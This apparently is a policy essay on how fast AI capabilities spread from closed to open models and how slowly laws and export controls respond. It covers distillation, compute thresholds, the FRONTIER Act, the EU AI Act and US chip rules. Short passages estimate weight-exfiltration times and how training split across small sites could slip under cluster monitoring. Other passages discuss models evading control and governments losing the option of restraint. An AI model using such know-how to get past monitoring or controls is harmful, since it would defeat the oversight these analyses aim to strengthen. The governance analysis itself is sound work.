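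The published lags also start from a closed model's release. Companies may have had the capability privately for months before then, which would make the time from its first appearance to its spread to everyone longer than the published lags.

In other ways, the danger may arrive sooner than the lag implies. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

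Attackers can also try again. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step network attack in only one of ten attempts. If that were its true success rate and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run on such a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used as benchmarks. Unlike the simulated networks, real networks have defenders who would notice repeated failures. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and users who adapt them could do better.

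Past lags are weak evidence of how long the next gap will last. AISI found some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule as before. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall. He writes that this is fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now", because each one brings more progress.

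The open-weight lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. The research firm RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing, mostly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, the lag would grow for the public even though those companies had fallen no further behind.

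### Five ways a capability gets out

Capabilities spread most simply when developers explain how they work. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, it also published a technical report and code for faster calculation, communication within the model and running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot claims that the design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing. That figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, but rivals can now test the design themselves. A law that controls only weights would not restrict this sharing of methods.

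Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is harder to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.ai, did not reply to questions. According to Semafor, the White House said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, but some experts doubted this.

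Only part of the White House's claim fits the dates. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and was unavailable from June 12 to June 30, so outsiders had about two and a half weeks with it before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. That is enough time to collect answers for a late stage of training, but hardly enough to build a whole model from them. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer. Zvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but doesn't come close to fully explaining Kimi K3, since it was also the largest open model yet.

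The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at writing attacks. A model trained on another model's answers learns most about the questions the developer of the new model asked. If the stronger model refuses to write attacks, its answers contain little to copy. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as its direct misuse. However, a smaller training budget could also explain Kimi K3's weak scores.

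Stealing a model's weights removes the lag for whoever has the file. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the transfer would take about nine days, giving guards much longer to notice it. A thief who could compress the file to a quarter of its size would need just over two days. Barnett adds that attackers might extract weights through hardware side channels, physical traces of a computation such as changes in power use. This would be much easier for a developer hiding a model from inspectors than for an outsider. None of the published lags accounts for undiscovered thefts.

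Cheaper hardware lets more people train or run a given model, and better methods reduce the cost further. In an invented example, if methods cut the computing needed to a third each year and a dollar bought 40 percent more computing, the cost of reproducing a capability would fall 4.2-fold a year. A compute threshold is set in operations, so falling chip prices do not move a project below it. But more organizations could afford to reach it, and inspectors would have more places to watch.

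A developer might also train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Chips training the same model have to exchange updates, which is fast inside a data center but slow between cities. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds, and each exchange between sites sends a terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, which takes 800 seconds. Sites that exchange updates after every step would spend 99 percent of their time waiting. If they can train separately for 500 steps between exchanges, that falls to 14 percent.

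Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to train models efficiently on hardware spread across different locations. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He thinks a competent developer might disguise the traffic, and that monitoring smaller clusters would intrude on many more people.

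### How quickly better methods erode a threshold

Methods improve even when nobody copies a particular model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Carlsmith's figure from earlier, a halving every eight months, is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which puts it at the bottom of that range.

In Epoch AI's data, the rate at which the training compute needed for a given capability falls depends heavily on which models one compares. GPT-4 scored 126.0 on Epoch's index in March 2023 after an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, or rather more, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 after about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and three months later an updated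 DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10²⁴. An eightfold fall in three months equals about 4,000-fold a year, which cannot be a lasting trend.

The first developer to reach a given capability often uses more compute than necessary. Followers know the capability is reachable, and they can use the leader's published methods, train on its model's answers or tune their models to the same tests. Comparing a leader with its followers therefore tends to give a higher estimate of how fast the required compute falls than averaging over many years of research does. The estimate also depends on the test, because a new method may help a great deal with mathematics and very little with predicting ordinary text. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess much of it.

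A regulator setting a compute threshold has to worry about followers, so the higher rates are more relevant. But followers move that fast partly because they have a leader to follow, and they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped.

If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln 100 ÷ ln r years to fall by a factor of 100. The table is calculated for a steady rate of decline and a training run of fixed length.

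| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | Chips needed in two years for a run that takes 10,000 now | Time until eight chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1,100 | 6.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 100 | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3 | 1.7 years |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since a model still has to fit in the chips' memory and easy improvements may run out. Even so, the range matters for how a law is written. If a fixed limit took effect 18 months after legislators chose the number, the computing needed would have fallen about 5-fold at the low rate and 465-fold at the high one. An agency that revised the limit every year could keep up at the low rate, but at the high rate it would soon have to inspect clusters as small as those that universities and small companies own.

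### Barnett's pathways

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. He puts them in four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Better methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer | Training across scattered sites; failed limits on research | |
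| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refuse inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Some losses of control are easier to reverse than others. Governments can in principle find chips and bring them back under inspection, and a government that refuses inspections can later change its mind. But governments cannot make researchers forget a method or prove that every copy of a file is gone.

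The pathways also reinforce one another. As methods improve, a hidden cluster of a given size can train a more capable model, so untracked chips become a bigger problem. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could undermine limits on research if it could do the research itself, because rules that restrict human scientists would then achieve much less.

These grades are Barnett's judgments, which he supports with reasons but not measurements or probabilities, and some are open to dispute. For example, he calls the influence of AI companies reversible, even though he expects those companies to grow richer and use their own systems for persuasion. A reader who doubted that governments could ever reduce that influence would move it one column to the left and worry about politics sooner. Barnett also gives new chip production and chips already sold the same grade, though he considers new production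 considerably easier to track.

Barnett warns that no clear signal marks the point of no return, because too much is still unknown. For example, nobody yet knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Nobody can reliably measure whether a system could start dangerous AI development by itself, either. He concludes that governments should act early, beginning with fairly cheap steps such as locating AI chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and making developers report capabilities and incidents.

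The same ignorance limits his case for urgency, since a government that cannot identify the point of no return cannot tell whether it is years away or already past. This matters little for a register of chips, which is useful either way and imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be distant, but much more for a halt to training, because halting ten years early would sacrifice ten years of benefits.

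Governments can still track trends without knowing where the threshold lies. AISI already does this for hacking by repeatedly testing open models. Officials could also track the number of AI chips outside known data centers and the size of the largest model trained across scattered sites. If all three measures worsened quickly, a government would have reason to act sooner, though it still wouldn't know how much time was left.

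## How fast law has moved

Open models have recently taken roughly four to seven months to match closed ones. As the table shows, even the fastest AI law with known dates took about a year to go from first proposal to enforceable penalties.

| Law | First proposed | Adopted | Main duties begin | Penalties possible from | Postponed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | No, but other parts were |
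| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Yes, from 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Passed the legislature by early June 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | June 2026 (draft) | Not adopted | One year after enactment | One year after enactment for most duties | Not applicable |

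The RAISE Act's effective date is January 1, 2027, not 2026 as Koonin writes. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law delays enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Davis Polk reports that the duties begin on January 1. Accounts from before the amendment gave an earlier date. For example, Palfreyman (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, told company lawyers in January to prepare for the law to take effect that year.

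Sources also differ on the date of the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, when its sponsors published a draft of a larger package. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill itself reached the House on July 23.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most were due in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026).

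### Counting the delay

One way to judge these delays is to compare them with the growth of AI's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models 64 months later, in August 2026. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI models can manage would double about nine times in that period, enough to go from one-minute tasks to nine-hour tasks.

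This overstates how slowly the EU responded to general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for them. It classified AI systems by intended use, which does not work well for a model that can write both poetry and computer code. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, and the European Parliament added its own in June 2023. Counting from Parliament's position, the delay was 38 months, or between five and six doublings.

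Legislators also chose part of the delay. The act came into force 40 months after the proposal, but developers then had a year before their duties began and another year before the Commission could fine them. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Legislators could have shortened these periods without drafting or negotiating any faster.

American states have moved faster with narrower laws. SB 53 took about 12 months from introduction to penalties, or fewer than two doublings. But California had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, which its governor vetoed, and the state took 23 months counting from that bill's introduction. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months, 19 of them after the legislature first passed it. New York replaced much of the act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety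 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Copying can save a state some drafting time, but New York did it after the original bill had passed.

METR thought progress might have sped up in 2024. If the time horizon doubled every four months instead of seven, it would double three times in 12 months, between five and six times in 22 months, and 16 times in 64 months.

These figures show how much models improved before the law could punish anyone. They do not show that the law was obsolete when it arrived, because a duty to assess a model for catastrophic risk applies to whatever model the developer has by then. But if legislators start work on a bill only after a particular model shows a dangerous ability, open models would probably have the same ability before the law took effect, even at California's pace. To control its spread, legislators would have to pass the law in advance, or officials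 would have to use a faster instrument.

### Instruments that work in days

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power:

- **Executive order.** On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that he also told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with such laws.
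- **Emergency powers.** On October 30, 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. His order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports.
- **Withdrawal order.** On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it on April 28, after making changes to satisfy the authority.
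- **Export rule.** The Commerce Department's rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad came out on November 16, 2026, and took effect three days later, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator can need a license even for chips it already owns if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters in China.

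Each of these actions relied on an older law that had taken a legislature months or years to pass. Italy's authority used European privacy rules adopted in 2016. The Commerce Department used export law, which exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Officials can therefore act quickly against an AI danger only if it falls under a power that legislators created for another purpose.

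A legal tool designed for another purpose may also do less than it appears to. Trump's order directed federal agencies but could not repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Privacy law let Italy stop a service that mishandled personal data, but it would have been little use against a model that handled data correctly while helping people build weapons.

Measures that are quick to adopt are often easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The June export directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A company planning a data center or a two-year research program has little reason to change its plans for a rule that may last only weeks.

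### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines slow duties with a fast emergency power. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They would have to publish a report on each new model by its release day and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

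More duties would apply to "large" developers, meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed the plan, and send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

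Because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly, the bill would also require "very large" developers to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify how to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, so much would depend on the regulations and the organizations' judgment.

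These assessments could take a long time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first license. Very large developers would then have a year to hire an organization, which would have to report at least every six months. If the first license came six months after the rules, the first report might not arrive until 30 months after enactment. At the seven-month rate, the time horizon would double about four times in that period.

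The emergency power has no such waiting period. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Suppose that the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

1. The company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by April 10.
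3. The provisional order lapses on April 15, so the Secretary has to issue a final order by then to keep the model suspended.
4. A final order issued on April 15 lapses on July 14 unless the Secretary makes a new finding from the facts at that time.

A company that broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and individuals who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. An independent rival that had already collected the model's outputs could keep using them.

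The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would gain a clear emergency power but could no longer improvise with other laws. That would protect companies from vague directives like the one Anthropic complained about in June. However, only the ordinary duties would cover dangers too slow or uncertain to count as "imminent".

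### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper and companies train larger models, the threshold starts to cover models that are no longer unusual. Better methods also let developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying below it.

The FRONTIER Act deals only with the threshold becoming too broad. Officials would have to review it at least every two years, taking better methods into account, but they could only raise it. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations at enactment would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. To keep covering that capability, Congress would have to pass a new act cutting the threshold to about a ninth of its original level.

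Some capable models are already well below the bill's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a third of that amount, and that the equally capable update of DeepSeek-R1 used only about a twenty-fifth. Today's frontier models are far more capable than either, so neither needs to be covered now. But a future developer with similarly efficient methods could build a much more dangerous model and still be exempt. The bill's spending tests have the same weakness, since a developer with cheap methods might never spend $1 billion.

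The EU gave officials more power to update its AI rules than California did. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can apply those duties to a smaller model if it judges the model to be as capable. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

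Delegation saves time, but it also lets officials extend a law to small developers without a vote. A legislature could limit this by letting the regulator lower the threshold only within a set range, or only for models that do well on specified tests.

Sunset clauses are another way to deal with outdated rules. A provision in the June draft displacing some state AI laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July bill's clause on state laws has no expiry date. A sunset puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the rule, so it works best where an outdated rule would do more harm than having none. In a divided Congress, a useful safety law with a sunset could disappear because the two parties failed to agree on a replacement.

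### The Congress elected in November 2026

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the new House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

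The Senate's 60-vote rule can stop a bill that has broad support. The House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it even though the vote was 57 to 43 in its favor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new Democratic majority will have one vote fewer than the 57 that failed to advance that bill.

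Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to the Associated Press, but it is very unlikely to become law while President Trump, who opposes slowing the industry, is in office. Disclosure and outside audits have better prospects. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support them. A majority can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Hearings and subpoenas cannot forbid a training run, but they can force companies to reveal information that would help Congress write a later law.

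The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Representative Jay Obernolte, its Republican author, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. The sponsors had already split their original draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on November 19. The revision would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

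Congress can move quickly when both parties and the president want a law. In September, senators introduced a nearly 500-page bill to speed up permits for energy and other infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Neither chamber gave the bill two-thirds support, so it might not have survived a veto. The law could help AI companies expand their data centers if faster permits bring new power plants and transmission lines into service sooner.

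The most significant AI restrictions that could pass in December concern chips. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
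- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

As of December 4, neither chamber had voted on the final package, but Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century. Attaching a bill to the act avoids a separate floor vote and makes the bill harder for the president to veto. This does not guarantee success, since Nvidia and the White House had a similar measure removed from last year's act.

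A safety law for frontier models could use the same route in 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act that December with its present timetable, the main duties would begin in December 2028, 30 months after the first draft. If Trump blocked it and his successor signed it in March 2029, the duties would begin in March 2030. The time horizon would have doubled more than six times between the first draft and that date, at METR's rate of one doubling every seven months.

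## How far one country's rules reach

A law that takes effect in time can still fail to reach a developer if the company, its data centers or its customers are in another country. Governments claim authority over a developer on four main grounds: where the company is based, where it trains its models, where it sells them and who made its chips.

### Four grounds for authority

Suppose a company has its headquarters in country A, trains a model in a rented data center in country B and sells access to it in country C. The factory that made the data center's chips used technology from country D. Each government has a different kind of power over the company.

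| Government | Its connection | What it can do | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company is based there | Fine the company, question its executives and give it orders that also cover its work abroad | Move its headquarters |
| B | Training takes place there | Inspect the data center and stop the training run | Train elsewhere |
| C | Its customers are there | Set conditions for sale, with fines or a ban for breaking them | Leave the market |
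| D | Its chips depend on technology from there | Block the sale of chips or attach conditions to it | Smuggle chips, rent them or find substitutes |

A, B and D can act before the model exists. C has little power over the company until the company starts selling, and almost none if it keeps the model for its own research. If the company publishes the weights, people in C can download them whatever C's law requires.

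Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments oversee both the training runs in their territory and the companies based there. Governments could deny large numbers of advanced chips to any developer that did not comply. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods he uses for comparison each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that control over chips would matter less if better methods or training across scattered sites made huge clusters unnecessary.

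Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States already applies its export law to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. One of these rules covers advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Washington can therefore regulate a Chinese company's use of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, even though a Taiwanese factory made them.

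### Selling into Europe

The European Union regulates foreign AI developers by setting conditions on access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on sale in the EU, wherever the company is based or trained the model. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the EU. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the EU has little control over when a developer in California trains its next model.

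European rules sometimes change products worldwide, which the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. For example, Apple put the EU's standard USB-C port on new iPhones in every country in 2023. When European privacy law changed in 2018, Microsoft extended the main new rights to consumers everywhere. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept the new law from covering them.

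AI companies have withheld or delayed products in particular markets. Meta's 2024 license for Llama 3.2 denied people and companies in the EU the right to use the versions that handle images. Apple released its main AI features on European iPhones about five months after American ones. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy when the country's data protection authority intervened. These individual cases do not show how often companies choose each response.

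The choice depends largely on what it costs to treat one market differently. In an invented example, a developer makes $40 billion a year in profit, $8 billion of it in the EU, and faces three possible rules:

- A safety test costs $100 million. The developer sells the same model everywhere, so customers outside Europe also get a tested model.
- A ban on one feature would cost $2 billion a year if the developer removed it worldwide. A separate European version costs $300 million, so the developer makes one.
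- A rule against selling in the EU unless the developer delays its next model worldwide would cost $15 billion. The developer gives up the $8 billion and leaves.

A country can redirect AI development abroad by requiring companies to follow its rules in order to sell there, when compliance costs little and companies offer the same model in every country. This is a weak way to slow development, because a company will leave the market if complying would cost it more than the market is worth.

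Separating users can also be too difficult to do quickly, which is why Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An order from the developer's home government can thus have worldwide effects that officials may not have intended.

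### When federal law overrides the states

In the United States, a federal statute can override state law, which is called preemption. This matters for frontier AI because most binding duties so far are in state laws, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California.

President Trump's December 2025 order could not repeal state AI laws, so it relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding part of a $42.5 billion broadband program. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

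Congress could preempt state AI laws directly, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The narrower House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. California, for example, could have kept a rule on automated hiring but could not have added its own limits on training.

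In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits, but these duties would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. A lapse would therefore have ended the federal safeguards just as states regained their power, leaving a gap in any state without a law ready.

The version Representative Trahan outlined in November would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. The federal rules would then be a minimum. This suits people who want to restrain development, because a state could still go further while Congress was deadlocked. Developers would face less certainty, since any large state could add its own duties.

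### Would strict rules drive developers abroad?

A company that leaves a country escapes only the rules that apply to companies located there. A developer that left the United States would still have to follow American rules when selling to Americans, and it would still need chips that the US government controls. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so few other countries could host a large developer soon.

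Research on other industries suggests that policy affects where skilled people live more than where companies put their plants. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed studies of pollution rules and found that strict rules could affect where companies put plants, mainly in polluting and energy-intensive industries. The effect was small compared with the effects of transport costs, local skills, past investment and closeness to related businesses. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) followed American scientists with many patents and found that state taxes had a large effect on where they moved.

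Neither result applies neatly to AI. Frontier developers have invested heavily in buildings, power and chips, so they should be even harder to move than most factories. Their researchers resemble Moretti and Wilson's scientists, but moving to another state is much easier than emigrating, and a safety rule does not cut a researcher's pay as a tax does.

Under the chip controls, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but appeared to be free to rent them abroad, and demand moved to neighboring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Some of Malaysia's new capacity served American companies, but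 Patel attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

Developers can therefore shift their computing to countries with looser rules within a few years without moving existing data centers, because each generation of models needs new ones anyway. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could take five gigawatts. But the Chinese companies that moved their computing abroad faced a ban on buying the chips they needed, which is a much stronger reason to go than a duty to test models. The companies themselves remained Chinese. A strict American rule would probably change where developers built their next data centers before it changed where their researchers lived. If the rule applied to American companies everywhere, it would still bind those that built abroad.

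Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, points out that limits on publishing research and model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. He thought strong rules on large training runs could slow American developers more, and that whether a developer could effectively move abroad was among the most important open questions.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

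The largest attempt by one country to slow AI in another began on October 7, 2022. That day, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Officially, the purpose was to hold back China's military. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the goal as slowing Chinese advances in AI.

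The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China that complied with the limit. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s.

In October 2023, BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density, which is computing power relative to the size of the chip. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a license. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted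 H20 imports.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners (listed in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

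The Trump administration then allowed sales of a better chip than the H20. Since January 15, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have decided case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, rather than presuming they would refuse. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment, and the exporter has to show that the sales will not delay American orders. The exporter can send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers.

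Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The license policy has therefore affected China's supply much less than one would expect from the number of approvals.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount to a company headquartered in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which took about four months to train on a thousand chips, would take more than five months on 750.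 A Chinese company can still rent enough to train a modest model, but far too little to train a frontier one.

The limit applies to one data center or a group of linked ones. A company might try to stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites, but the sites would probably count as linked if they shared the work of training one model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data center refuses to name its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

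The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies that report their shipments. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

A court might not accept all of this. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends no chip or software to the customer. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already forbade such rentals, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it the power to restrict them. The House has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would remove much of the doubt.

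### Enforcement after Megaspeed

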